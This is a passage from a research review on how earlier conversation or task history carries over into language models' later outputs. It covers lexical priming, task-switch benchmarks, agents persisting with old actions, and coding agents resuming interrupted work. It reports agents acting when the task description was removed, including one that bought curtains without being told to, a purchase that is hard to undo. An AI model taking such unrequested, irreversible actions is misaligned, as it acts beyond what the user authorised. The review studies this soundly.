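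Directly after the block, the noun's probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off at about 20 copies in the three models that Wang tested this way. In the new clause, the probability usually peaked early and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, the noun's average probability fell from 0.223 after three copies to 0.065 after 30. With this clause, the average probability peaked before 30 copies in 12 of 13 models.

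Wang's main statistic is the drop from a word's highest probability to its probability at 30 copies, divided by the highest probability. Its average was above zero in all 13 models, ranging from 0.14 to 0.73. But the statistic can't be negative, because the highest probability is never lower than the one at 30 copies, so random variation alone would make the average positive. The average probability at each number of copies is a better test. In about a quarter of the 65 combinations of model and clause (13 models and five clauses), it was still highest at 30 copies, with no earlier peak.

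To find out which property of the block was responsible, Wang replaced the block in four of the models. Wang then measured the probability of the target noun in the new clause and the total probability of a list of words related to the target in meaning.

| What came before the clause | Probability of the target | Total probability of related words |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of the target | 0.042 to 0.260 | 0.003 to 0.015 |
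| 3 copies of the target | 0.027 to 0.294 | 0.005 to 0.027 |
| Nothing | 0.001 or less | 0.002 or less |
| 30 random nouns | 0.001 or less | 0.002 to 0.004 |
| 30 words related to the target | 0.012 to 0.031 | 0.105 to 0.316 |
| 30 copies of "table" | 0.001 or less | 0.001 or less |

The target had a high probability only when the block repeated the target itself. A long block was not enough, and neither was repeating another word. Related words raised the target's probability somewhat, which is an effect of meaning, but they mostly raised each other's. The words in that block came from the same list as the related words in the last column, so even the large figures in that column mainly reflect exact repetition.

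The six conditions explain why the target becomes likely better than they explain why its probability falls with further copies. When the block doesn't contain the target, the target's probability never peaks, so those conditions can't show why it later falls. A block with three copies and 27 other nouns would have separated the effect of the number of copies from the effect of block length. Even after 30 copies, the target was still at least 40 times as probable as with no block.

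One possible reason for the fall is that a clause like "The word I keep thinking about is" leads readers to expect a new word. Wang therefore tried clauses that call for the repeated word, such as "The word repeated above is". The average probability still peaked at 5 or 10 copies in all four models and then declined. An ideal reader would only become surer of the answer with more copies. Simple lexical recency doesn't easily explain the decline either, since it predicts that every further copy should help.

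A reply to a new request is more like the new clause in Wang's experiment than the slot right after the block of repeated nouns, because the user's message separates the reply from the old material. If Wang's result extends to ordinary conversation, the pull of old words should be weaker at the start of a reply than inside a reply that has already begun to repeat them. That extension is uncertain, because ordinary conversation is very different from 30 identical nouns in a row.

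Some of the difference between base and tuned models that Ren and Wang attribute to training may also come from the prompt format. In their sentence task, the tuned Qwen2.5-7B showed less than half the priming of its base model. In Wang's test, the same tuned model reached a higher peak in the new clause than its base model, 0.209 against 0.134. Wang gave both versions plain text, whereas Ren and Wang put the tuned models' items into chat format. The two tests differ in other ways too, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of format.

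### Keeping the structure or the theme and changing the words

In structural priming, speakers reuse the form of a recent sentence. English can describe a transfer with a preposition, as in "The princess gave a book to the man", or without one, as in "The princess gave the man a book", which is called the double-object form. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, showed seven base models a sentence in one of these forms and had them complete a fragment such as "The student sent a". A classifier labelled the form of each completion. The table gives averages over the seven models.

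| Sentence before the completion | Completions with a preposition | Double-object completions |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence that describes no transfer | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| The other transfer form | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| The same form, no shared content words | 27.3% | 9.0% |
| The same form, with a noun in common | 33.3% | 21.2% |

The difference between the second and third rows is structural priming: 7.4 percentage points for the prepositional form and 4.7 for the double-object form. The double-object result is better evidence that something other than words carries over, because that form has no marker word to repeat. A prepositional sentence contains "to" or "for", and repeating that word would be enough to produce the same form again.

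The first two rows show that after any sentence about a transfer, models were more likely to write about another transfer, even in the other form and with different nouns and verbs. A shared noun raised the figures further, especially for double-object completions, so words and structure seem to reinforce each other. In Phi-2, shared words made up 14% of the two sentences' combined vocabulary when the model had reused the double-object form of an unrelated sentence, and 6% when it hadn't.

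These effects depend partly on the automatic labels. Pucci and colleagues labelled 2,700 completions from three of the models by hand. When the sentences shared no content words, the effects in the hand-labelled data were mostly in the same direction but smaller, and only one comparison was statistically reliable. With 100 completions per condition, this sample could easily have missed a small effect.

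Sentences in different languages share hardly any words. *Towards Human Cognition* (2025) cites earlier research in which transformers reproduced structural priming across languages better than an older type of network did.

Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, looked at a wider range of structures in everyday dialogue. The study broke each turn into grammar rules, such as a noun phrase made of an article and a noun, and counted how many rules from the preceding human turn reappeared in the reply. It compared this count with the count for a random turn from another conversation, using eight base models and the tuned version of each.

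The tuned models' replies shared more rules with the preceding turn than the base models' replies did, but they also shared more with the random turn, because they contained more grammatical material. The preceding turn had a larger effect in the base models, where the odds that a rule would appear in the reply were about 3.2 times as high if it came from the real preceding turn rather than the random one, compared with about 2.4 times in the tuned models. As with repeat rates, total overlap is a misleading measure of carryover, and the corrected figure is consistent with Ren and Wang's finding that tuning weakens the influence of recent text. But a real preceding turn also shares its topic and many of its words with the reply, so Eberstadt's figures do not isolate the effect of structure.

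A theme can persist as well. One part of *IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with conversations that open with an evocative paragraph, for example about an Arctic expedition. Two turns of neutral technical material follow, and then a creative request, such as inventing a name or a slogan. The control version opens with something like a standard for shipping containers. Another language model compared the two answers and scored how much the theme had influenced the answer in the themed conversation. The 17 models averaged between 42 and 52 on a scale whose highest band ends at 95.

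However, the scoring doesn't separate theme from wording. An answer that repeated no words from the paragraph could score at most 20, so an average above 42 means that at least three answers in ten must have repeated some. The result could also come from models inferring what the user wants, since someone who has just written about the Arctic might well like an Arctic name. Models with stronger thematic carryover also broke more of the constraints in the request, which suggests that the influence was not always welcome.

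### How far the pull of words can reach

Lexical recency is most plausible as an explanation when exact strings carry over. The distance setting that GPT-5.2 kept from the UMAP code was a short piece of text in the history, and a reused layout of headings and code blocks is much the same.

Priming could also tip a choice between tasks if the model chooses by naming one. Suppose two tasks are equally likely and the name of one has come up three times. In Ren and Wang's sentence task, three occurrences made a word about 2 to 6 times as probable in the tuned models. If the same factor applied to only the repeated name, that task's probability would rise from 0.5 to somewhere between 0.65 and 0.86. The players in the alchemy game chose potions by name, so priming may explain part of their repetition. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because a menu of options mentions every task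 just before the model chooses, and the tuned models' priming declined within a few short sentences.

Even a weak tendency to repeat recent words at the start of a reply may have a large effect, because a reply that opens like the previous one is likely to continue like it. Lexical recency might therefore bring back a whole task, as with the second Python tutorial, even if nothing in the model represents that task.

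New wording removes most of this effect. Suppose a user has asked for three summaries and now lets the model choose whether to "condense" a text or "translate" it. Neither option repeats the word "summary". Association in meaning might favour "condense", but in Wang's test, 30 related words in a row raised the target's probability to at most 0.03. Structural priming persists when the words change, but it may not favour either option, because a summary and a translation can use the same sentence structures.

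If the model still chose to condense much more often than its baseline preference predicts, it would have to be treating the two descriptions as the same activity. That would be compatible with discourse continuation, inferred user intent and local consistency, but not with lexical recency. The priming studies can't show whether this happens, so an experiment on task choice needs to vary how much wording the old task shares with the new options.

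## Experiments that change the task and keep the history

The priming studies measured the effect of single words without changing the task. In the experiments below, a model receives a new task after a history of a different one. This is the most direct way to provoke intrusion or a stale action, though a lower score after the switch may reflect distraction rather than repetition.

Repeating the old task after an explicit new request also seems to be evidence against inferred user intent as the cause, since someone who asks for algebra presumably doesn't want another film review. But if the model failed to detect the request, its output could still be based on its best inference about what the user wants.

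### Task switches in a chat

Gupta and colleagues say their study is the first of task switches in conversations with language models. They used five datasets: news articles to summarise, tweets with a question about each, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and multiple-choice exam questions on abstract algebra and on human ageing. In the main results, a model saw six turns from one dataset and then a question from another. The table shows the results when that last question was about algebra. The first row gives accuracy without any history, and the other rows give the percentage change from that figure.

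| Earlier turns | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 31.3% | 58.6% | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| Algebra | +16.2% | +0.3% | −1.4% | +32.9% |
| News summaries | −10.4% | −7.6% | −19.3% | −22.6% |
| Film reviews | +1.8% | −9.2% | −13.1% | +12.2% |
| Questions about tweets | −14.1% | −7.6% | −12.3% | −8.5% |

Most of the switches lowered accuracy, but the losses are smaller than they look. The test had only 99 questions, so Llama's 19.3% loss after news summaries, Mistral's 22.6% and GPT-4's 9.2% after film reviews each come to about five questions. Three of the four models could hardly do the algebra even without a switch, since they scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The results also varied a lot between runs. GPT-3.5 lost 14.1% after questions about tweets in the main results, but a separate breakdown in the same paper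 shows a 6.5% gain for the same switch.

When the last question was a film review, switching tasks changed accuracy by between −5.3% and +2.7%. On open-ended tasks, some switches raised scores. GPT-4's score on questions about tweets, for example, rose by 25.6% after six film reviews. The score compares each reply with a short reference answer, so GPT-4 may have scored higher because a history of one-word answers made it more concise. If so, its brief style carried over and raised the score, which means the direction of a change in score is weak evidence of whether anything carried over.

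Gupta and colleagues therefore also measured how far the history moves a model away from the reply it would otherwise have given. Let $r^*$ be the model's most probable reply to the new message $u_{L+1}$ when there is no history. The *task-switch sensitivity* is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P_\theta(r^* \mid u_{L+1})}{P_\theta(r^* \mid u_{L+1}, h)}\right],$$

averaged over questions and histories. If a reply has a probability of 0.6 without the history and 0.3 with it, the logarithm is about 0.69. A value of zero means that the history makes no difference to that reply on average, and a negative value means that the history makes it more probable. The measure needs no correct answers, so a developer could apply it to real conversations. It does need the model's probabilities, which weren't available for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

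For algebra after film reviews, Llama's sensitivity was 9.91, which means the original reply became about 20,000 times less probable. But $r^*$ is a whole string of text, and a small change of wording or layout can make that exact string very improbable. Llama's highest sensitivity, 31.51, came after six turns of algebra, when the task had not changed. So $\tau$ measures how much a history alters the reply, including changes that are unrelated to the old task or that improve the answer.

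Intrusion is more likely to show up in format failures. The models had to put their answers between tags, and a script marked a reply as wrong if it couldn't extract an answer. After a switch, GPT-3.5 and Mistral were prone to such failures on the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 and Llama on the film reviews. But the count doesn't separate intrusions, such as "positive" in reply to an algebra question, from other failures, such as a long derivation that never settles on an option.

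To check whether any unrelated history would lower accuracy as much, the researchers had Llama and Mistral generate 20 random exchanges and used samples of these as the history. Accuracy changed on algebra, most of all for Llama, but not on film reviews. They conclude that the change of task is the main cause of the losses. That is reasonable for film reviews, although there was little loss to explain. The larger losses were on algebra, where Llama also did worse after the random exchanges, so distraction remains a possible explanation.

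Two further attempts to predict the losses had little success. The losses didn't correlate with the average length of the earlier replies, and correlated only weakly with a ranking of task similarity by four chatbots. These results neither test nor rule out any of the four explanations of repetition, because the scores don't distinguish answers that continue the old task from answers that are wrong for another reason.

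### Later versions of the chat design

All four of those models date from 2023 or earlier, and later studies have extended the design more than they have repeated it. In *Multimodal Task Interference*, Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026) added images, combining three text datasets with three image datasets. They tested GPT-4.1-mini and three open models after one, three or five examples. After five text examples, scores on image tasks were 19% to 43% lower than after five examples of the same image task. After five image examples, scores on text tasks were only 1% to 8% lower.

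These percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the baseline is a history of the *same* task instead of no history. This baseline is used so that both conditions contain a history, and a difference can't come from the mere presence of one. But examples of the same task also help. Film reviews raised Mistral's algebra accuracy by 12% compared with no history, yet that is still 16% below its accuracy after six algebra questions. Against the same-task baseline, its loss after news summaries grows from 23% to 42%. A large "interference" effect can therefore be mostly the loss of help from same-task examples.

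The same problem affects the study's clearest sign of altered style. GPT-4.1-mini's answers to questions about pictures averaged 1.69 words after other picture questions and 3.69 words after multiple-choice maths questions. A typical change was from "yes" to "Yes, the leaves are large", which the scoring penalised. Kawarada and colleagues suggest that the text history had locked the model into a more elaborate style. But the earlier maths answers came straight from the dataset's answer key, so they were presumably just option letters, and the model can't have been imitating that format when it gave longer replies. More likely, it had gone back to its usual full sentences because it no longer had examples of one-word answers about pictures.

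Comparing the switched histories with one another is more informative. With five examples, GPT-4.1-mini's scores fell by 18.5% on average when the old and new tasks had different answer formats and by 11.9% when the formats matched. Whether the two tasks differed in requiring reasoning made no reliable difference. Lexical recency, which covers formats as well as words, roughly predicts these results, but a matching history also gives the model useful examples of the required format. In the open models Pixtral and Gemma 3n, changing the format had no reliable effect.

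In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) studied the problem without language. They trained small transformers to predict the output of a function from pairs of inputs and outputs. Each training sequence came from a single function, either linear or quadratic. Each test sequence began with up to 20 linear examples, switched without warning to up to 20 quadratic ones, and ended with a quadratic problem.

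More linear examples increased the errors on the quadratic problem, while more quadratic examples reduced them, with diminishing returns. The experiment had no user and no vocabulary to repeat, so this kind of carryover can occur without inferred user intent or lexical recency. Treating all the examples as evidence about one function is reasonable for a model that has seen only sequences with a fixed source, as in Feder and Urbanke's test with changed sources.

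The effect of training order fits this reading. Models trained on linear functions first and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest on quadratic problems, while models trained on a random mixture were the least robust. For a model trained on the mixture, a run of linear examples is good evidence that the function is linear. It is weaker evidence for a model whose recent training was all quadratic. The researchers caution that they are not making a quantitative claim about large pretrained models. The errors also show only that the predictions were poor, not that the models had returned to the linear rule.

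Accuracy can also fall when the task stays the same. Rød and colleagues cite an earlier test in which the chat model Vicuna-13B answered all questions about short stories correctly when each story had its own context, but only about 75% when eight stories shared one. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes task interference from "attentional residue", in which irrelevant material in a single prompt affects later reasoning without any switch of task. If a task-switching experiment scores only accuracy, its results will include both effects.

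### Agents that act without a readable task

An agent's next action is easier to interpret than a wrong answer, because the experimenter can check whether the action belongs to the old task. Liu and colleagues first tested what agents do when the task description is missing. They took situations from the middle of recorded agent runs and replaced the task description with "xxxx", but kept the earlier actions and observations, the current observation and the list of available actions. The prompt allowed the agent to ask the user a question instead of acting.

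They tested five models on 400 situations, with ten replies to each. The situations came from ALFWorld's household chores, ScienceWorld's simulated science experiments and WebShop's simulated online shop. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model and the most capable of the five, often acted anyway:

| Environment | All situations | Context suggests a next step | A choice is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
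| ALFWorld | 81.3% | 99.7% | 28.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 36.7% | 60.2% | 1.8% |
| WebShop | 94.6% | 100% | 89.2% |

When an agent has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, the obvious next step is to open the safe. If it has picked up the phone but not yet gone anywhere, it still has to choose a destination. In WebShop, having selected every option on a product page suggests buying the product. This difference in context affected the smaller models less. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B acted in 99.5% of replies when the context suggested a next step and in 95.4% when a choice was open.

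A model that replies this way isn't necessarily ignoring the user, because the agents in the recorded runs could see the task and their actions are evidence of what it was. In one WebShop case, the history showed that the agent had just selected grey curtains. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the user's goal was not explicitly stated, reasoned that grey was probably the required colour, and bought the curtains. If its written reasoning reflects what it was doing, it was inferring the user's intent from the history. The inference was sensible, but a purchase is hard to undo and the model could have asked.

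Acting without a task is also not always a mistake, because opening a safe or looking around a room can serve many goals. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, checked which actions depended on details of the missing goal. Among Qwen3-8B's ALFWorld replies that acknowledged the goal was missing, only 48% of the actions depended on such details. In WebShop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged the gap in 920 of its 960 actions, and the judge found that all 920 depended on the missing details. Recognising that information was missing was not enough to make the model ask for it.

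Lexical recency doesn't easily explain why agents act more often when the next step is obvious, because that step is usually a new action, such as opening a safe for the first time. Discourse continuation, inferred user intent and local consistency all predict that the agent will continue a sequence already under way. The test can't distinguish between these three explanations because the input contains no competing task.

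### Agents that receive a different task

The replacement test supplies that competition. Liu and colleagues substituted a complete new task for which the next action in the recording was unsuitable, and verified by replay that the new task was still achievable from that point. Suppose the next recorded action was to select blue, and the new task asks for red. Selecting blue then counts as *source-action persistence*:

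$$A_{\text{all}} = \frac{\text{replies that issue the old task's next action}}{\text{all sampled replies}}.$$

They applied this measure to 458 pairs of old and new tasks, with five replies to each new task. They tested seven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters before and during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Here the examples were successful runs in one environment. The table shows four of the models before fine-tuning and after 800 training steps.

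| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% → 14.3% | 0.6% → 6.6% | 7.4% → 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% → 18.9% | 1.0% → 9.1% | 6.3% → 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6% → 42.9% | 0.0% → 16.3% | 0.1% → 19.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 6.0% → 55.0% | 2.2% → 33.1% | 4.9% → 22.9% |

Persistence rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. The scoring could explain part of the rise, because replies that the script couldn't parse counted as non-matches, and a model that hadn't yet learned the required format would have produced more of them. But persistence also rose between step 20 and step 800 in the same 20 combinations, so learning the format probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Training Qwen3-8B on all three environments together also increased its persistence, though by less in ALFWorld, from 0.6% to 7.2%.

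Before fine-tuning, the Qwen models repeated the old action in only about 1% of replies in ALFWorld, so they nearly always dropped it when the task changed. The test did not include GPT-5.6 Sol. That model acted on "xxxx", but this doesn't show that it would keep to the old plan after reading a clear new task.

It is also unclear how much of the persistence comes from the history. An agent holding a phone next to a drawer might put the phone in the drawer even with no record of its earlier actions. The replacement test keeps both the history and the current observation, so it can't separate their effects. Measuring carryover would require repeating the test with the same observation and new task but without the earlier actions.

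Lexical recency is again a weak explanation, because the old task's next action usually hasn't happened yet and ALFWorld's menu lists the suitable actions alongside the unsuitable one. Local consistency fits, because the earlier steps appear as the agent's own, and so does discourse continuation. In the fine-tuning runs, the actions always matched the task stated at the top, so when the two conflict, the model may give more weight to a long series of actions than to one sentence. This kind of training would also strengthen a habit like the copycat problem.

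Inferred user intent is a less well-supported explanation, though the evidence against it is limited. Liu and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-8B on demonstrations by GPT-5.4 that began each step by restating the task. Persistence still increased between step 20 and step 800. This was the model that correctly wrote that two cellphones belonged in the safe and then put one in the drawer. A replay starting with a walk to the safe completed the new task in seven actions, so a solution was available. The model had processed the request at least well enough to repeat it, but this is one case. The persistence curves cover all replies and do not show how often the old action followed a correct restatement.

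### What training might do to the task description

Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches agents to rely less on the task. When a recorded agent buys a product, a model can predict the purchase by comparing the product with the task, or by detecting that the agent has selected all the options. Both methods give the right prediction, so training on the recording doesn't favour the comparison with the task.

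To look for such a change, they measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. They averaged the weights from reply tokens to task-description tokens across all layers and attention heads. They used the same 500 prompt-reply pairs per environment at every stage of training, so changes in what the model wrote could not affect the measurement. Attention to the task description fell overall during training, while attention to the current observation rose. In 20 of the 21 combinations, most individual heads attended less to the task description at the end of training than at the start.

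This is consistent with the suggestion but doesn't prove it, because tokens after the task description can absorb information from it, so a model can use the task without attending to it directly. The researchers added the replacement test for this reason. The rise in attention to the current observation also suggests that some of the stale actions may come from the present scene rather than the record of past actions.

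Persistence can increase without recorded demonstrations. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions itself and learns from rewards, its persistence rose from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld and from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop. A copycat account based purely on predicting an expert's actions does not explain this result. In both kinds of training, the task never changes partway through a run, so the agent rarely loses anything by assuming that its current course serves the current task.

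Their remedy penalises this loss of dependence directly. For each recorded reply, let $L_{\text{src}}$ be the average prediction cost per token (the negative log-likelihood) under the original task, and $L_{\text{rep}}$ the cost of the same reply under a different task. A model that uses the task description should find the reply more surprising under the wrong task. The ratio

$$\rho = \frac{L_{\text{rep}}}{L_{\text{src}} + \epsilon}$$

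captures how much more, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training then minimises the usual loss plus a penalty, which is the average over a batch of examples of

$$0.3 \times \max\left(0,\ \log \frac{\rho_{\text{before}}}{\rho_{\text{now}}}\right),$$

where $\rho_{\text{before}}$ is an example's ratio before fine-tuning and $\rho_{\text{now}}$ is its current ratio. To take invented numbers, suppose a reply costs 1.0 under its own task and 1.5 under another before fine-tuning, and 0.20 and 0.22 later. The model now predicts the reply much better, but the ratio has fallen from 1.5 to 1.1, because the model predicts it almost as well under the wrong task. The example adds $0.3 \times \log(1.5/1.1) \approx 0.09$ to the loss before averaging over the batch. If the ratio stays at 1.5 or rises, the penalty is zero.

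With the penalty, Qwen3-8B gave more attention to the task description and repeated the old action less. On kinds of task it hadn't trained on, its average success rate rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. Two other models improved by 3 to 6 points. These gains depended on using a wrong task worded similarly to the right one; with a randomly chosen wrong task, success stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because a reply is already improbable under an unrelated task, so the model has little to learn from the comparison.

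A version of the penalty for reinforcement learning also reduced persistence, from 12.6% to 8.6% in ALFWorld and from 34.8% to 28.4% in WebShop. So weak dependence on the task seems to contribute to stale actions, and strengthening that dependence helps somewhat. The penalty leaves the rest of the input unchanged, so it can't show what guides the agent when the task doesn't.

### Coding agents that return to unfinished work

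*Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on work closer to a normal working day. The agent starts a task, works on four other tasks in the same software project, and returns to the original task several times before submitting it. A typical session has 22 requests and 15 changes of task. In the matched control session, the agent receives the same requests for the original task with nothing in between. Both sessions are scored only on whether the final code for the original task passes the same hidden tests.

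This measures resumption, which is almost the reverse of task repetition. The agent is supposed to return to an old task rather than leave it behind, so it can fail by carrying over too much from the other tasks or by retaining too little from the original one. Each task had its own copy of the code, and every request named the copy to work in, so correct work on one task could not damage another task's files.

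All seven agents did worse with interruptions, by 6.0 to 15.0 percentage points (11.5 on average). Claude Opus 5 completed 53.5% of the 200 tasks without interruptions and 41.5% with them, while GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 52.5% to 38.0%. Sessions without a final submission counted as failures, and longer sessions presumably have more opportunities to end that way. The experiment also had no control with an equal amount of unrelated material, so the gap includes any effect of a longer history.

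Chang and colleagues found a smaller average gap when the other tasks involved files in the same folders as the original task (8.1 points) than when they involved different folders (14.9 points). We might expect the opposite if the failures were mainly intrusions, because the details of similar work are easier to confuse with those of the original task. However, working in the same folders may have taught the agents something useful about the relevant code, which could have hidden some intrusion. The two groups also contained different original tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

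The researchers read the session records for signs of two problems. In *requirement-state loss*, the agent forgets or contradicts something it established earlier in the same task. In *cross-task interference*, it brings requirements, files or scope from another task into the current one. The researchers describe one failure of each kind but don't report how many they found.

The example of lost information comes from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash working on Click, a library for command-line programs. The agent had to change how the library treats a default value of "true", but leave simple yes-or-no options alone. A later request extended the rule to defaults that a function computes. After the interruption, the agent protected yes-or-no options in the new part of the code but not in the old part, because it assumed the earlier request was already done. Nothing from the other tasks appeared in its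 code. In the uninterrupted session, it handled both parts correctly.

The example of interference came from GPT-5.6 Sol, in a task on Moto, a library that imitates cloud services for testing. The agent returned to the right copy of the code and made the intended repair. But when submitting, it inspected the changes in all five copies and never produced a usable submission for the original task. The other tasks intruded in a sense, because they affected what it treated as part of the submission, but the agent did not resume any of them. It may have taken a request to finish the current task as a request to finish all the open tasks. That would be a failure to infer intent, and would have more to do with the scope of the request than with a preference for the latest task.

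A test of a possible remedy gives some idea of how much each problem matters. The researchers added a *router* to the agent software OpenCode, which shows the model mainly the parts of the history that belong to the current task. They then added a memory that summarises each task's requirements, progress and remaining work. Completion rates in the interrupted sessions rose at each step:

| Agent's context | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
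|---|---|---|
| Full history, handled as usual | 31.5% | 43.0% |
| With the router | 42.5% | 46.5% |
| With the router and the memory | 47.0% | 48.5% |
| Uninterrupted, handled as usual | 46.5% | 49.0% |

The router accounts for most of the recovery. Removing the other tasks' messages may have helped by keeping those tasks from interfering, but it also shortens the input and leaves less to distract the model. When a history grows too long, OpenCode compresses it into a summary, and the version with the router also told the model to preserve the requirements and progress of every suspended task. Some of the router's gain could therefore come from information that the ordinary summary would have lost. The further gain from the memory is clearer evidence that information was lost or hard to find, since the memory restates what the agent needs to know about the task.

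Restating the task can improve accuracy substantially, even without a summary of progress. In a test reported in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025), a Claude Sonnet model read about 64,000 tokens of material from other subjects. Its accuracy was 19% when the task description appeared only at the top and 36.2% when it was repeated. An agent that returns to a task after a dozen other requests faces a similar problem, because the original requirements are far back in its history.

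The gap in Switch-SWE is therefore poor evidence for any of the four explanations of task repetition. To make it better evidence, the researchers would have to count the failed submissions that contain identifiable material from another task and compare that number with the chance overlap between tasks in the uninterrupted sessions.

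## Experiments that remove the model's earlier replies

One experimental design keeps the current request and removes the model's earlier replies. If a mistake disappears along with them, something about those replies probably contributed to it, though this design is less good at showing what. When an experimenter instead changes the task and keeps the history, the old requests, the old replies and the amount of text all remain possible causes of a repeat.

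### Five versions of the same conversation

Huang and colleagues used 350 real conversations of five to ten turns. They took 200 from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 150 from a similar collection called ShareLM. From the second turn onwards, four models answered each user message with the full history and with four reduced versions of it. GPT-5 compared each reply based on a reduced history with the one based on the full history, for quality and for staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of its verdicts and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on topic.

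| What the model saw before the current request | Quality comparable to full history | Focus comparable to full history |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, with each reply cut to a one-sentence summary | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 models |
| Only the previous turn | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 models |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 models | 2 of 4 models |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 models | 0 of 4 models |

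The criterion is lenient, because results counted as comparable if their error margins overlapped. Even so, most of the text in the earlier replies seems to have helped little.

Keeping the full conversation history sometimes made the model's replies worse. In one conversation, the user asked why a training method for neural networks divides by a running estimate of the variance, and then whether this would slow down a network that was far from the right solution. With the full history, the model listed eight general benefits of the division, six of which answered the first question again. In another, the user asked for a small test function, and the model reproduced most of a long function from the first turn. With summaries instead of the full history, the model answered the new request in both conversations.

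These are fairly clear cases of task repetition. The summaries still described the old task, and the user's messages were the same in both versions, so knowing about the old task was not enough to make the model repeat it. This fits the idea that the model copies its earlier replies, or learns from them as worked examples, better than the idea that it infers the task from the user's requests. But the researchers picked both examples from cases in which the judge had preferred the summary version. Summaries also shortened the models' replies by roughly 25%. This might itself be carryover, since the summaries make each earlier reply look one sentence long and the model may imitate that length.

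More seriously, the placeholder version also gave the model an instruction that the full-history version lacked. The instruction said that the earlier turns had already been answered and had passed, and it ended "Focus only on answering the user's most recent message." Either removing the Python tutorial or adding this instruction could have helped Qwen3-4B come closer to reflecting on the tutorial. The instruction is also close to what an experimenter would write to test the role of inferred user intent.

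For GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B, the researchers also split the results by type of request. Earlier replies helped with requests that referred back to the conversation and made little difference, on average, to self-contained ones. That small average difference could mean that earlier replies rarely mattered, or that they helped in some conversations and caused intrusions in others.

Most of these comparisons used the earlier replies from the original conversations, which another model had written. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did better with those replies than without them. When the researchers gave each model its own earlier replies instead, these two did better without them. Models may rely more heavily on their own work, as local consistency predicts. But the WildChat replies came from GPT-4 models and were probably better than the ones these two smaller models wrote themselves.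 Separating the effect of authorship from that of quality requires showing a model the same text under different names.

### How often earlier replies led to errors

Huang and colleagues use the term *context pollution* for errors, false claims and habits of style that spread from a model's earlier replies to later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged it in 104 of GPT-5.2's 729 replies (14.3%), across 59 of 150 WildChat conversations.

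| Category | Flagged replies | What carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Intent override | 39 | The story, assumptions or task structure of an earlier reply, against the current instruction |
| Code carryover | 30 | Incorrect code, or syntax from a language the user had dropped |
| Factual hallucination carryover | 27 | A false claim |
| Reasoning trace carryover | 6 | A wordy or repetitive way of reasoning |
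| Formula carryover | 1 | A formula that didn't apply |

The categories add up to 103, one short of the reported total. Intent override is the most common, but it accounts for only 5.3% of all the replies. It is also the only category that comes close to task repetition. A model can repeat a false claim, for instance, while doing exactly what the user has just asked. Even intent override covers more than repeating a task. In one example, the user introduced a new location into a story and the model confused it with an earlier one.

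The annotator had to infer a cause from a single transcript, which is difficult. For example, GPT-5.2 attributed an economics paper about a car-scrappage programme to the wrong three authors. Huang and colleagues suspect that an earlier reply had drawn on other work by those three, but the quoted reply doesn't name them. The model might have made the same mistake without any conversation history.

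The researchers could measure a background rate by taking replies that GPT-5.2 wrote without seeing its earlier ones, placing them after the original history, and asking the annotator to look for pollution. Anything the annotator flagged would be a coincidence, so subtracting the background rate from 14.3% would give a better estimate of carryover.

### Replacing the replies with filler

Huang and colleagues tested whether any long history would cause the same errors, using the 96 flagged replies in the three largest categories. They replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length and left the user's messages unchanged. The filler was random Wikipedia passages for intent override and false claims, and random Python code for code carryover. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and the annotator found no pollution in the 96 new replies. The researchers conclude that the content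 of the earlier replies matters more than the length of the history.

The researchers chose these cases because an error had occurred. GPT-5.2's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so some of the errors would have gone away if it had answered again with the original history. If half of them recurred, for example, 48 of the 96 would have vanished with no change to the input. The researchers don't report rerunning the cases with the original history, so the size of the filler's effect is unknown.

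Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation for a count of zero. Even if the 96 cases were not especially prone to error, and a second attempt had only the overall 14.3% chance of being flagged, we would expect about 14 flags. If the cases were independent, the probability of no flags would be $0.857^{96}$, or less than one in a million. They aren't fully independent, since several came from the same conversations, but this probably isn't enough to make chance a plausible explanation.

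However, this calculation assumes that the annotator could flag an error equally well in both versions, which may not be true. Its instructions define pollution as harm caused by the assistant's earlier replies. If it read the new reply after the filler, those earlier replies were only Wikipedia passages or random code, so it was very unlikely to find pollution even if GPT-5.2 had made the same mistake. Its average confidence rose from about 0.75 in the original cases to about 0.95 with the filler, which would make sense if the filler made the verdicts easy. A fairer test would check for the specific defect, such as the old distance setting in the t-SNE code, regardless of its source.

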